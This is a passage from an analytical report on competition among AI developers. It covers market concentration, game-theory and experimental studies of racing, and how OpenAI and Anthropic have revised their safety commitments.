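Other measures give somewhat longer lags. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates a lag of about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for the research group Epoch AI, finds a gap of six to seven months in cybersecurity. On these measures, the market leader does not look out of reach. But as Raschka points out, companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If a leader were using an unreleased model to speed up its own research, its public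 lead could stay at three months while its real lead grew.

Open-weight models also matter commercially. Cloutier and colleagues think that the Chinese models Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3 can do many of the coding tasks behind Anthropic's rapid revenue growth. They report that Fireworks, which runs open models for customers, processes more than 40 trillion tokens (small pieces of text) a day, twice as many as OpenAI's service for software developers did at the end of March. In November 2026 The Record reported that the Republican chairs of two congressional committees had warned about American companies' use of cheap Chinese models, citing Airbnb and DoorDash among their examples.

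Prices have fallen too. According to INET, OpenAI cut the cost of generating output by 92% between March 2023 and October 2024. Mozilla found in September 2026 that the best open model scored three points below the closed leader and cost 60% as much. Cloutier and colleagues describe investors' fear that the leading developers may lose their profit margins if open models remain good enough and much cheaper.

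Business customers seem willing to switch. Begeek's *OpenAI revient sur Anthropic chez les professionnels* (2026) draws on data from Ramp, which provides corporate cards and expense software. Anthropic overtook OpenAI among American businesses in May 2026, with a share of 41% to 39%, but OpenAI was gaining on it by August. Customers moved between the two according to performance, price and rules on data. Ramp's customers are not a random sample of American companies, and a company that pays for two services may still depend heavily on one of them.

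Customers can also use several models, for example by giving routine work to a cheap one and difficult work to the best. Mozilla says open and closed models can both handle tasks that take less than eight hours. If most work is like this, the best model may win only the hardest part of the market, though that part could still be very valuable.

### Where the market is concentrated

The market for consumer chatbots looks much less open, though estimates vary widely. EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026) covers website and app use across six chatbots in September 2026 and reports that each rival had less than 10%. Qué!'s *El mapa de la IA cambia en un año* (2026) puts ChatGPT's share of web traffic at 56.4% in October. Hale's *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time* (2026) reported in June that a growing number of consumers were choosing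 Google's Gemini.

These figures measure different things, so they do not form a trend. The 81% includes mobile apps and leaves out Meta AI, which Constantin (2026) describes in *AI search is fragmenting, ageing and filling with ads* as gaining on ChatGPT. Even the lower shares are large. Under the 2023 American merger guidelines, a market is highly concentrated if the squares of the companies' percentage shares add up to more than 1,800. A share of 56.4% alone contributes almost 3,200. The comparison is rough, because web visits are not sales.

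Closed models also account for about 80% of use and 96% of revenue, according to research cited in Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026). If so, they earn about six times as much as open models for the same amount of use. Brookings attributes this to lock-in, since developers build their software around one company's model and find it expensive to switch. When OpenAI changed how other companies' software could reach its GPT-3.5 model, hundreds of applications had to make costly adjustments. But customers might also pay more because closed models are better or more reliable, and Ramp's data suggest that many can switch when they want to.

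Fewer companies control what AI developers need to build and run their models. Nvidia supplies most of the specialised chips, and Brookings says three companies control about two-thirds of the world's cloud computing capacity. These suppliers could become the gatekeepers that INET warned about. A dozen developers might therefore compete fiercely while most of the profit goes to their suppliers.

Large platforms also control how products reach people. Google can put Gemini into its search engine, Chrome browser and Android phones, while a new company has to persuade people to visit its website or download its app. This helps a weaker product attract users, but it doesn't guarantee success, and ChatGPT became popular without a phone or browser of its own.

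### How Google won search

Internet search also had many competitors at first. Vaheesan (2026), in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*, recalls that Google overtook AltaVista, HotBot and Lycos from the late 1990s by making a better product. This is a notable concession because Vaheesan works for the Open Markets Institute, which supported the government's case against Google. The history of search also shows why the number of AI developers today is weak evidence that several will survive.

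Google later paid browser developers, phone makers and mobile networks to make its search engine the default. The Justice Department and 11 states sued in October 2020, and in August 2024 a federal court ruled that Google had illegally monopolised search. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Court Endorses Behavioral Remedies, Rejects Structural Relief* (2025) explains how the contracts protected Google's lead. Rivals that could not reach enough users lacked the search and click data they needed to improve, and had less reason to invest. The court also found that Google had raised the price of advertising in ways advertisers did not notice. This supports the view that customers suffer without competition.

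The court found ample evidence that lawful conduct, including better search results and steady innovation, had played an important role in Google's position alongside the contracts. This was one reason it refused in September 2025 to make Google sell Chrome. Instead, it banned exclusive contracts and ordered Google to share some of its data and search results with qualified competitors. Google may still pay to be the default as long as the deal isn't exclusive and lasts no more than a year.

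AI influenced that decision. MediaPost's *Google AI Created Unknowns In Judge's Search Remedies* quotes Judge Amit Mehta's finding that no rival had yet taken market share from Google, although he thought generative AI might change that. He also wanted to prevent Google's power in search from spreading to AI, so the ban on exclusive contracts covers the Gemini app. The Reason Foundation's *Google avoids court-ordered breakup as AI revitalizes competition* concludes more optimistically that new technology threatened Google's business before the court could finish its work.

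Both sides have appealed. Google argues that it won by competing on merit, while the states want to ban its payments for default placement altogether. Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports that Google and the Justice Department have asked for a hearing as soon as 9 December 2026, more than six years after the first lawsuit. If a case about an AI monopoly took that long, the court would be ruling on a market that had since moved on by several generations of models.

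The monopoly in search may not be repeated in AI, because businesses pay large bills for AI and have reason to test the alternatives, whereas most people pay nothing for search and rarely compare results. But people who use a free chatbot on a phone are more like search users. The business market could therefore remain competitive while one company comes to dominate the consumer market.

### A race without a winner

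The market can reward speed even if nobody wins it permanently. Suppose a developer earns an extra $2 billion for every month that it has the best model. If its closest rival will match that model on a fixed date, a month of extra testing costs the developer $2 billion. If the rival can catch up only by studying the finished product, the same delay mostly postpones the extra income, because the rival has to wait too. Open-weight developers may learn a good deal from the leaders' released models, but OpenAI and Anthropic each do their own research on their own schedules. The three-month lag in open-weight models is therefore little help in estimating what a month's delay would cost either company.

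Being late could hurt a company more if the market grows more slowly. Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026) estimates that businesses spent $177 billion on AI, more than four times as much as a year earlier. Menlo has invested in Anthropic, so it has an interest in the market being large. When a market grows that fast, several companies can grow quickly without taking customers from one another. But Kharazian's *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026) finds that AI spending in Ramp's data rose only 1.65% in October, or about 22% a year if that rate continued. If the whole market slowed to that rate, companies that wanted to keep growing fast would have to win more business from their rivals.

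Belief in a decisive prize can cause a race even if the prize doesn't exist. In the earlier Stag Hunt, a firm gets 2 if it ships alone and 3 if both firms test. If both wrongly believe that shipping alone brings 4, they think they are in a Prisoner's Dilemma, so both ship and each gets 1. They may never discover their mistake, because neither ever ships alone.

A company can have reason to ship early even if it thinks a winner-takes-all outcome is unlikely. Suppose it believes there is a 10% chance that one firm will win a prize worth $1 trillion, and that delaying a month for extra testing would lower its own chance of being that firm, if there is one, by five percentage points. The delay then costs it an expected $5 billion (0.1 × 0.05 × $1 trillion). If it values the testing at less than that, it will ship early.

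Trout makes a similar point about the heads of AI companies, who describe artificial general intelligence as something that could transform or even end human civilisation. Their companies' behaviour depends more on whether they believe this than on whether it is true. In 2025 investors valued OpenAI at about 75 times its annual revenue and Musk's company xAI at about 800 times. They clearly expected enormous growth, but not necessarily a single winner.

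Falling prices and open-weight models are therefore good evidence against an ordinary commercial monopoly, at least among business customers, but they may do little to slow a race. A chief executive who expects AI to start improving itself next year can accept all of Raschka's findings and still think the next few months will decide the race.

### Data that would settle the matter

To find out whether one firm is winning, researchers would need each company's share of revenue over several generations of models, separately for businesses and consumers. The most useful figure would be how many customers leave when a rival releases something better. If the leader keeps nearly all its customers, the market is tipping toward it. Researchers would also need to know how far apart the companies' unreleased models are, which only the companies or outside evaluators with access could tell them.

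The reward for releasing a model quickly is easier to test. Companies sometimes release a model late for reasons unrelated to its quality, such as a chip shortage or a technical fault. Researchers could check whether these companies still had lower revenue a year later than similar companies that released on time. If most customers came back within a few months, an equally long delay for safety testing would probably cost much less than developers fear.

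Internal forecasts and investment plans would be better evidence of what executives believe than market data, which can't show this. Plans to spend more than the company could recover without dominating the market would be especially good evidence.

Testing the claim that competition protects the public requires yet another kind of data. Researchers could check whether a developer loses more customers after an accident that hurts its customers than after an equally serious one that hurts only third parties. They could also check whether insurers charge less for catastrophe cover when a developer has better safeguards, if any insurer is willing to sell it.

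## Whether a clear leader helps or harms cooperation

A company that is a year ahead of its rivals can spend several months on extra testing and still come first, while a company that is only a week ahead can't. On this reasoning, an AI industry with one clear leader should be more careful than one in which five companies are level. But a leader that strong may see little need for an agreement, and its rivals may be unable to punish it for breaking one. The rivals may also take bigger risks to catch up.

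### Spending a lead on safety

In *Against SURA*, Alexander (2026) thinks a global pause in AI development offers the best chance of survival, but wants safety-minded companies to have a plan in case the race continues without one. The careful companies at the front would pause together, for as long as it would take the nearest company that doesn't share their concerns to catch up. They would "burn the lead" on research into keeping AI under control, then release their system just before the others caught up. A single careful company six months ahead of everyone could pause for six months, while two careful companies level with each other and two months ahead of a third could pause for only two. They would pause as late as possible because systems on the brink of superintelligence could help with the research. Alexander calls this plan dangerous but finds it hard to think of a better one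 for a race that nobody can stop.

Armstrong and colleagues' race model supports the basic idea, since a leader that knows the size of its lead takes more precautions when the lead is larger. But a lead helps only if the leader wants to use it for safety. A careless leader that is a year ahead may use the time to get further ahead. The plan also doesn't always need a single leader. The two companies with a joint lead are equals who have to trust each other, because either could secretly keep working during the pause and end up two months ahead of the other.

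A lead can also shrink faster than the leader expects. Suppose a company is six months ahead and announces a five-month pause. If its rival responds by moving staff from safety to capabilities and works 25% faster, it closes the gap in 4.8 months and wins by about a week. A secret pause would avoid provoking the rival, but it would also give the rival no reason to slow down.

The lead may be too short for any of this to matter. In the pseudonymous post *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) describes Anthropic as racing to the most capable AI it thinks it can control, so that it can then pause and use up its lead. CA23 expects that lead to be less than a month. CA23 calls the strategy deeply flawed, but grants that it is one of the few plans anyone has worked out in full and that Anthropic's commercial success gives it influence over policy. The three-month lag of open-weight models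 doesn't show how much time Anthropic has, because its closest careless rival could be another developer of closed models.

### Order from a dominant actor

Unequal groups may also find it easier to pay for things that benefit everyone. The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that a member who gains enough from a shared benefit will provide it even if nobody else contributes. In the earlier example, none of four equal companies would fund a $100 million research project alone. If one company instead gains $120 million from the project and two others gain $40 million each, the large company pays for it and is still $20 million better off. The small companies do even better, gaining $40 million each without paying anything, which Olson called the exploitation of the great by the small.

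Charles Kindleberger, an economic historian, made a similar argument about countries in *The World in Depression* (1973). He thought the slump of the 1930s was so deep and long because Britain could no longer stabilise the world economy and the United States was unwilling to. A stabiliser would have kept its market open to other countries' goods and lent money in the crisis. Political scientists developed this into hegemonic stability theory, the idea that a dominant state can supply order that a group of equals would not. In AI, such a state might pay for inspections, share safety research and withhold chips from developers that cheat.

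One depression is weak evidence for a general rule. Robert Keohane replied in *After Hegemony* (1984) that states can go on cooperating through international institutions after the dominant power that helped create them declines. If so, a dominant power may matter more for starting cooperation than for keeping it going.

A more serious difficulty is that a rich company can pay for a testing method that everyone uses, but it can't exercise restraint for its rivals. When one of the three labs in Gan's model slowed down alone, it achieved only about 27% of what a common rule would have. A dominant actor therefore has to make the others comply and keep to the limit itself. Weaker actors may have no way to hold it to that limit, and a dominant actor that does well without an agreement needs more trust before it will cooperate.

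### Racing ahead for safety's sake

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they thought it took safety too lightly, and the belief that careful people should be at the front of AI development has shaped the company since. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Shaya Zarkesh (2026) argues that this belief speeds up the AI race. Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, came to lead an internal research infrastructure team and left about three months before the letter appeared. Zarkesh dated the letter 26 November 2026 and updated it on 1 December.

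One argument is that people who think their company is more likely than its competitors to do good have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, which makes it easier to justify compromises on safety. According to Zarkesh, Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all, then planned to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and later came to see progress towards self-improving AI as desirable. Zarkesh believes the company has sped up the race by advancing the frontier, putting pressure on OpenAI and Google, and helping Chinese developers, who can train their own models on the output of Anthropic's models.

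Suppose two well-meaning companies are competing, and each thinks there is a 10% chance of disaster if it wins and a 20% chance if its rival wins. Working faster would raise a company's chance of winning from 50% to 60%, which seems to lower the danger by one percentage point, while the haste adds back only half a point. Each company therefore sees speeding up as a safety measure. But if both do it, their chances of winning return to 50%, and their combined haste raises the danger by a full point.

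If one of them decided that its rival was almost as careful, with a 12% chance of disaster, speeding up would seem to reduce the danger by only 0.2 points and would no longer be worthwhile. Zarkesh makes the same point about Anthropic. The more charitably it sees its competitors, "the harder it becomes to justify its own acceleration on safety grounds". The company and those employees who would find it painful to think that their work had done harm therefore have an incentive to remain pessimistic about competitors. In Tan's model, a state's faith in its own methods gives it an extra reason to deploy first, and Zarkesh adds a reason why that faith might survive evidence against it.

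The letter is informed testimony about how people at Anthropic reason, but it can't show how fast the race would have gone without the company. OpenAI and Google had commercial reasons to hurry anyway. Anthropic could also be right about its rivals, and then its speed might lower the danger as long as those rivals did not speed up in response.

Some of the steps Zarkesh praises support the case for a lead. Anthropic has embedded outside evaluators, delayed its next large training run and moved a substantial number of capabilities researchers to safety. A leader can make sacrifices like these without falling behind, though the letter doesn't show how much of its lead Anthropic gave up.

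Anthropic declined to comment on the letter, according to a Business Insider report cited in Faisal's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Says the Lab's 'Only We Can Do AI Safely' Stance* (2026). The company's usual defence is the "race to the top". IT之家's *Anthropic离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈* (2026) reports Zarkesh's answer that Anthropic has alienated the companies it hoped to influence. Zarkesh wants Dario Amodei and Sam Altman to talk to each other more. The letter treats OpenAI's publication of closely guarded data on its models' progress as a real gesture of good faith, while acknowledging that OpenAI may expect to benefit from a rule based on those data.

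### An AI race in the laboratory

If companies that fall behind become reckless, a clear leader could make its competitors more dangerous. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in an idealised AI race, but their evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker than the title suggests.

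Participants played online in pairs, each in the role of a company. In every round, both chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a player forward 1 step and Unsafe 1.5 steps. Players also earned 1 unit of money each per round if both chose Safe and 2 each if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from the fifth on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, for an average of nine. The player with more steps at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

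A winner who had chosen Unsafe could lose everything earned in the race. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60%, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds faced a 30% risk. After every round, players could see each other's moves, earnings, progress and risk.

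Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people, of whom 340 finished. The main analysis starts from the second round and covers 2,888 decisions by 338 people in 172 pairs.

#### The predictions that failed

Before collecting data, the researchers registered two main predictions, neither of which held. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and each person's attitude to risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, to predict Unsafe play. Players chose Unsafe 55.8% of the time with a maximum of 60% and 56.4% with a maximum of 90%.

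The researchers added the 10% group later, and its members chose Unsafe 64.0% of the time. The difference from each of the other groups was only just statistically significant (p = 0.049 after correction for multiple comparisons). The groups also took part at different times and differed in nationality, with South Africans making up 69% of the 10% group but only 23% of the 60% group. Nationality didn't clearly predict Unsafe play, but the comparison is still less reliable than one between groups formed at random.

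The size of the prize may explain why the difference between 60% and 90% had no effect. These are a player's expected earnings in a nine-round race:

| Maximum risk | Both always Safe | Both always Unsafe | One Unsafe move against a rival who is always Safe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 109.2 |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 103.0 |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 99.4 |

Two players who always play Unsafe do very badly when the maximum is 90%. But a single Unsafe move against a Safe rival gives a player a half-step lead, which is enough to win the whole prize. That move is almost as attractive at 90% as at 60%. The experiment therefore represents a winner-takes-all market reasonably well, but it is less suited to representing a collective action problem in the 10% group, where two Unsafe players can expect slightly more than two Safe ones.

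#### What the exploratory analysis found

With the main predictions refuted, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns. The clearest was that earlier Unsafe moves predicted later ones. In the simpler version of the analysis, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high after a rival's Unsafe move, equivalent to going from a 50% chance to about 70%. Players who began with an Unsafe move also tended to make more of them later.

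Some of this may reflect differences between pairs, because two reckless players will seem to copy each other even if neither does. The researchers had preregistered a type of regression that accounts for such differences. In that regression, the effect of a rival's Unsafe move on a player who had just played Safe was smaller and narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057).

The experiment is decent evidence that recklessness spreads between rivals, but only weak evidence that players who are behind take more risks. When both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, those who were further behind were more likely to choose Unsafe next. This effect was barely significant if the analysis took account of each player's opening move (p = 0.048) and not significant if it didn't (p = 0.113). Among players who had themselves just chosen Unsafe, the estimate had the opposite sign, with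 those further ahead more likely to choose Unsafe again.

Fernández Domingos and Han also built a model in which successful strategies spread by imitation. When success strongly affects which strategies spread, always playing Unsafe does best at a maximum risk of 10%. At 60%, the best strategy is to start Unsafe and then copy the rival, and at 90% it is to start Safe and then copy the rival. But the model fits the real data best when success hardly affects which strategies spread, so the good fit does little to explain why people played as they did.

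The distance between rivals may also matter. Genakos and Pagliero (2012) studied professional weightlifters and found that those just behind the leaders took greater risks, while those further down the rankings took fewer. If companies behave like this, a leader has more to fear from a rival a month behind than from one two years behind, and a very large lead might reduce risk-taking in the race.

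Everyone in the AI race experiment started level, so it doesn't test what happens when one side begins with more money or power. A setback hurt only the player who suffered it. No group developed technology without a rival, so the experiment can't measure how much of the Unsafe play was due to competition.

### Unequal resources

Hauser, Hilbe and colleagues (2019) studied that question in *Social Dilemmas among Unequals*, using a mathematical model and an experiment. Players repeatedly decide how much of an endowment to put into a common fund. They may differ in endowment and in productivity, which is how much each unit they contribute adds to the fund.

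A simple two-player version shows how these differences interact. Suppose A and B together receive 100 units each round and can contribute everything or nothing. The fund multiplies each contribution by the contributor's productivity, and the players share the total equally. If either player fails to contribute, both stop forever. As in Dasdan's condition, cooperation lasts only if both players put enough weight, δ, on the next round:

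| Endowments (A, B) | Productivity (A, B) | Lowest δ at which both contribute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50, 50 | 1.6, 1.6 | 0.25 |
| 75, 25 | 1.6, 1.6 | 0.75 |
| 50, 50 | 1.9, 1.3 | 0.37 |
| 75, 25 | 1.9, 1.3 | 0.23 |
| 75, 25 | 1.3, 1.9 | None |

In the second row, A puts in 75 and gets back 80. It could gain 15 this round by contributing nothing, and would lose only 5 in each later round, so it has to be very patient to keep contributing. B, who puts in 25 and also gets back 80, has a strong reason to continue. If A had more than 80% of the endowment, it would be better off without cooperation.

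When A is also the more productive player, however, giving A most of the money makes cooperation easier than an equal split would. When A is rich but less productive, as in the last row, A puts in 75 and gets back only 72.5, so no amount of patience is enough to sustain cooperation.

Hauser and colleagues reach the same conclusions in their general model. Extreme inequality prevents cooperation, but if players differ in productivity, some inequality of endowments can be necessary for it. Their experiment supported the model. Total earnings were highest when the more productive players had the larger endowments, and cooperation quickly broke down when those players had the smaller ones.

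For AI, this suggests that cooperation depends partly on which developer is rich. A company with most of the computing power might be willing to pay for shared safety research if it is also unusually good at that research. But these players were contributing to a fund rather than competing for first place. A large prize for the winner would give the rich player another reason to defect.

### Unequal power to punish

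A dominant actor can enforce cooperation only if its punishments are effective. *Asymmetric Enforcement of Cooperation in a Social Dilemma* (Nikiforakis, Normann and Wallace, 2010) reports an experiment in which members of a group contributed to a common fund and could then pay to reduce one another's earnings. In some groups, certain members could reduce others' earnings by more for the same payment. These groups cooperated about as well as groups whose members had equal power to punish and whose punishments were just as effective on average.

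Pairs may be different, because a weak player facing a strong one has nobody to help it. In *The Effect of Power Asymmetries on Cooperation and Punishment in a Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (Bone, Wallace and colleagues, 2015), strong and weak players met repeatedly and could punish each other. Defectors were most likely to start cooperating when their partner cooperated. Punishment brought no further benefit, and in some circumstances it made the punished player more likely to defect and to retaliate.

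Neither experiment offers much support for the idea that a leader can simply discipline its rivals. In both, no participant could gain a decisive advantage, because one who lost a round could still punish in the next.

#### Avoiding bullies

Weak players that can avoid a strong one may not need to punish it. In *Avoiding the Bullies*, Foley, Smead and colleagues (2021) simulated agents that visit one another and contest a resource. Each agent can be aggressive or give way. When both give way, each gets a payoff of 0.6, and an agent that gives way to an aggressive one gets 0.4. A fight between two equally strong agents is the worst result for both. When all agents are equally strong, they learn a convention that prevents fights, such as hosts always giving way to visitors.

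Foley and colleagues then ranked the agents and gave the higher-ranked agent in each fight a payoff between 0 and 1. Once that payoff exceeds 0.4, the top agent does better by fighting than by giving way, so it becomes a bully that is aggressive at home and when visiting. When 20 agents met at random, the convention collapsed at a payoff of about 0.7, after which the top half were always aggressive and the bottom half always gave way.

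When agents could choose whom to visit, most of them kept to the convention at every level of inequality. Bullies received few visitors or none. Their share of the population peaked at about 20%, at a payoff of 0.7, and was only about 15% at 0.9. In another version, an agent's power depended on its past winnings. Agents that cooperated well became popular and powerful, then turned aggressive and lost their visitors. They then lost their power too, so no inequality lasted.

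Foley and colleagues show that the weak can limit a bully's influence without organising against it, but the result is not especially fair. When ranks are fixed, all the other agents visit the lowest-ranked agent, which gives way to them all.

Avoidance is also only partly possible in the AI race. Customers can leave a company that behaves badly, and small developers can share safety tests with one another instead of with the leader. But developers can't choose whom they compete against, and nobody could avoid the effects if a rival's system caused a global catastrophe.

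#### When equal treatment rewards defection

An agreement that everyone wants can still fail if it treats unequal actors the same way. Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026) study this problem in *Fairness over Equality*, using programs that learn by trial and error. Researchers often encourage such programs to cooperate by penalising differences between their rewards, but this works badly when some programs have a built-in disadvantage.

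One of their examples is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which one prisoner has an earlier conviction that adds five years to any sentence. If both prisoners cooperate, the disadvantaged prisoner serves six years and the other serves one. If the disadvantaged prisoner defects alone, he serves five years and the other serves three. Defecting cuts the difference from five years to two, so a program that penalizes inequality has a reason to defect.

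Demir and colleagues instead compare each program's reward with the best and worst it could get. When both prisoners cooperate, each is two-thirds of the way up its own range, so neither seems to be doing better. The researchers also hold programs with more influence over the environment to a higher standard. In unequal versions of standard test games, programs learned to cooperate faster with these changes than with existing methods.

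Most of the earlier studies that Demir and colleagues review find that unequal players cooperate less, but the studies differ on which players are responsible. Several find that disadvantaged players defect more often, while another finds that players with high rewards are especially unlikely to cooperate. Both are plausible, since the rich player in the two-player fund above has less reason to cooperate, while the player who is behind in a race may have less to lose by gambling.

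### Which gaps help

Taken together, these results suggest that the effect of a gap depends on its kind and on who benefits from it:

| Gap | More likely to help if | More likely to harm if |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A lead in time | The leader wants to spend it on safety and rivals can't close it by rushing | Rivals are close enough to gamble, or the leader uses it to get further ahead |
| Resources | The richer side can also do the most for safety | The richer side gains little from an agreement |
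| Outside options | The weaker side can take its business elsewhere | The stronger side does well without an agreement |
| Power to punish | The strong punish defectors and others can still punish the strong | The strongest side can break an agreement without consequences |

The findings on resources are the most solid, because Hauser and colleagues' experiment agreed with their model. The evidence is weakest on leads in time, although the most confident claims about AI concern them. The effect of outside options is hard to judge because participants in these experiments couldn't leave with a guaranteed payment. Foley and colleagues' simulations suggest that giving weaker players outside options could do more for cooperation than reducing the power of stronger players.

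A modified version of Fernández Domingos and Han's race could test the open cases. One player in each pair would start 0, 1 or 4 steps ahead, and a setback would wipe out both players' earnings. If a secure lead makes a race safer, players who start 4 steps ahead should choose Safe more often than those who start 1 step ahead, and their rivals should not become so reckless that total danger rises. Some pairs would play with one rule changed, such as letting the leader leave with a guaranteed payment or letting only one player fine the other. Comparing these pairs with the rest would separate the effects of outside options and punishment from the effect of being ahead.

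If people varied as much as they did in the original experiment, about 90 pairs in each group would usually be enough to detect a difference of ten percentage points in how often leaders chose Unsafe. A difference of five points would take about 370. The researchers should also tell some players, truthfully, that their rival had played more safely than average in an earlier race. If leaders who learned this slowed down, it would support Zarkesh's view that distrust of rivals keeps a race going. If they went just as fast, the prize would more likely be what keeps it going.

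## Whether competing AI developers have cut safety

Leading AI companies have weakened some of their written safety promises since 2025, and one, Anthropic, gave competition as a reason. There is less evidence that competition has made them do less safety work, and several of their decisions in 2026 favored safety. Promises and conduct should be judged separately, because a company can drop a promise it has never had to keep, or keep every promise while giving its testers less time.

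### OpenAI's clause on careless rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers AI that could cause severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI promised not to release models with "High" capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement until its safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk. For models at the more dangerous "Critical" level, it promised safeguards during development too.

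The April 2025 version also allows OpenAI to lower its own requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. OpenAI says this last condition is meant to avoid "a race to the bottom on safety". Fortune (2025) quoted critics of the clause, including Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with threats from advanced AI.

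There is some logic to the exception, because a careless rival limits what OpenAI's safeguards can achieve. Suppose three developers each have a model that could help a criminal make a biological weapon, and the criminal tries all three. Two developers each block 95% of such attempts and the third blocks 20%. If the safeguards fail independently, the criminal has about an 82% chance of getting help from at least one model. If one of the careful developers then blocks only 50%, the chance rises to 90.5%. Without the careless rival, the same change would have raised it from about 10% to 52.5%.

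But other developers can reason the same way. If the other careful developer also relaxes to 50%, the criminal's chance rises by only another 4.5 points, to 95%. Each time a company relaxes its safeguards, the next relaxation looks less harmful, and each company decides for itself what counts as a meaningful increase. OpenAI's promise to stay more careful than the careless rival would stop two companies from repeatedly undercutting each other, but it would let every developer become only slightly more careful than the least careful one.

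The clause clearly exists because of competition, since it concerns only what rivals do. Its existence doesn't show that OpenAI has lowered any safeguard. If OpenAI follows its own conditions, it will publicly announce any use of the clause. In May 2026, when OpenAI published a separate document about its legal duties, it said the framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

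In the new framework, OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk, for a reason unrelated to rivals. OpenAI said persuasion didn't fit the definition of severe harm.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic made a stronger promise in 2023. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy think tank GovAI, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. It dropped that commitment on 24 February 2026.

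Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to "a collective action problem". If one developer paused while others pressed on with weak protections, Anthropic argues, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The company now separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It promises to delay development only in certain situations:

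| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
| --- | --- |
| It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor is close | To delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can argue this | To match or exceed their overall level of protection, and to delay as needed |
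| It has strong evidence that a competitor uses a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

None of these promises requires Anthropic to pause in a close race against a careless competitor, the situation that matters most for the race to the bottom. The second promise resembles a player's strategy in a Stag Hunt, because Anthropic will be careful if the others are. But Anthropic needs strong evidence that all of them are. If it had four such competitors and were independently 95% confident that each was careful, it would be only 81% confident that all four were.

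#### Was competition the cause?

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the new policy when announcing it. First, its tests had become ambiguous, so it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, some of the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve. Anthropic cited a RAND report that found the highest standard of protection against theft by the most capable intelligence agencies was "currently not possible" and would probably need government help.

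A company without rivals would also have faced the ambiguous tests and the impossible security standard, but the old policy already required Anthropic to stop if safeguards were missing. Competition best explains why Anthropic no longer wanted to promise that. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Firstpost reports that Anthropic also cited "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider.

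This is the clearest case of a developer weakening a safety promise because of its rivals, but the evidence comes from the company itself, and blaming rivals makes a company look better than admitting that its promise was badly designed or too expensive. Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen", so it was acting on what it expected competitors to do. Such an expectation is enough to start a race to the bottom, even if it is wrong.

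Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments. Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise its policy, but that doesn't fully answer the charge. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* says the company presented its original commitment as unconditional and could have written a conditional one if that was what it meant. I think the commenter is right that moving from an unconditional commitment to a conditional one was a major change.

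Anthropic's new policy drops a promise about future restraint but requires more disclosure in return. The company must publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months and, in some circumstances, let outside experts review it. It also kept its main existing safeguards, the protections against chemical and biological weapons it introduced in May 2025, and promised to maintain or improve them.

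An earlier weakening, recorded in the policy's change log, has attracted less attention. Anthropic introduced a stricter security standard for its models in May 2025, and on 14 May it narrowed that standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. The standard had previously explicitly excluded only the most sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. Anthropic said the dangers did not require protection against the wider group, partly because few employees would be able to steal a model. The timing looks convenient, but Anthropic did not mention competitors in its explanation.

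### Less time for testers

Cristina Criddle's *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time*, published in the Financial Times in April 2025, comes closer to showing a cut in safety work. It reported that testers had six months to examine GPT-4 before its release in 2023, while some testers of o3, which OpenAI was about to release, had less than a week. People familiar with the process told the newspaper that tests had become less thorough as the company came under pressure to release models quickly. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous capabilities were found only after two months.

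The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* notes that the new framework appeared shortly after these reports. The framework requires tests before each major release but sets no minimum length for them, so a one-week review would not necessarily violate it. OpenAI told the Financial Times that automation had made its tests more efficient.

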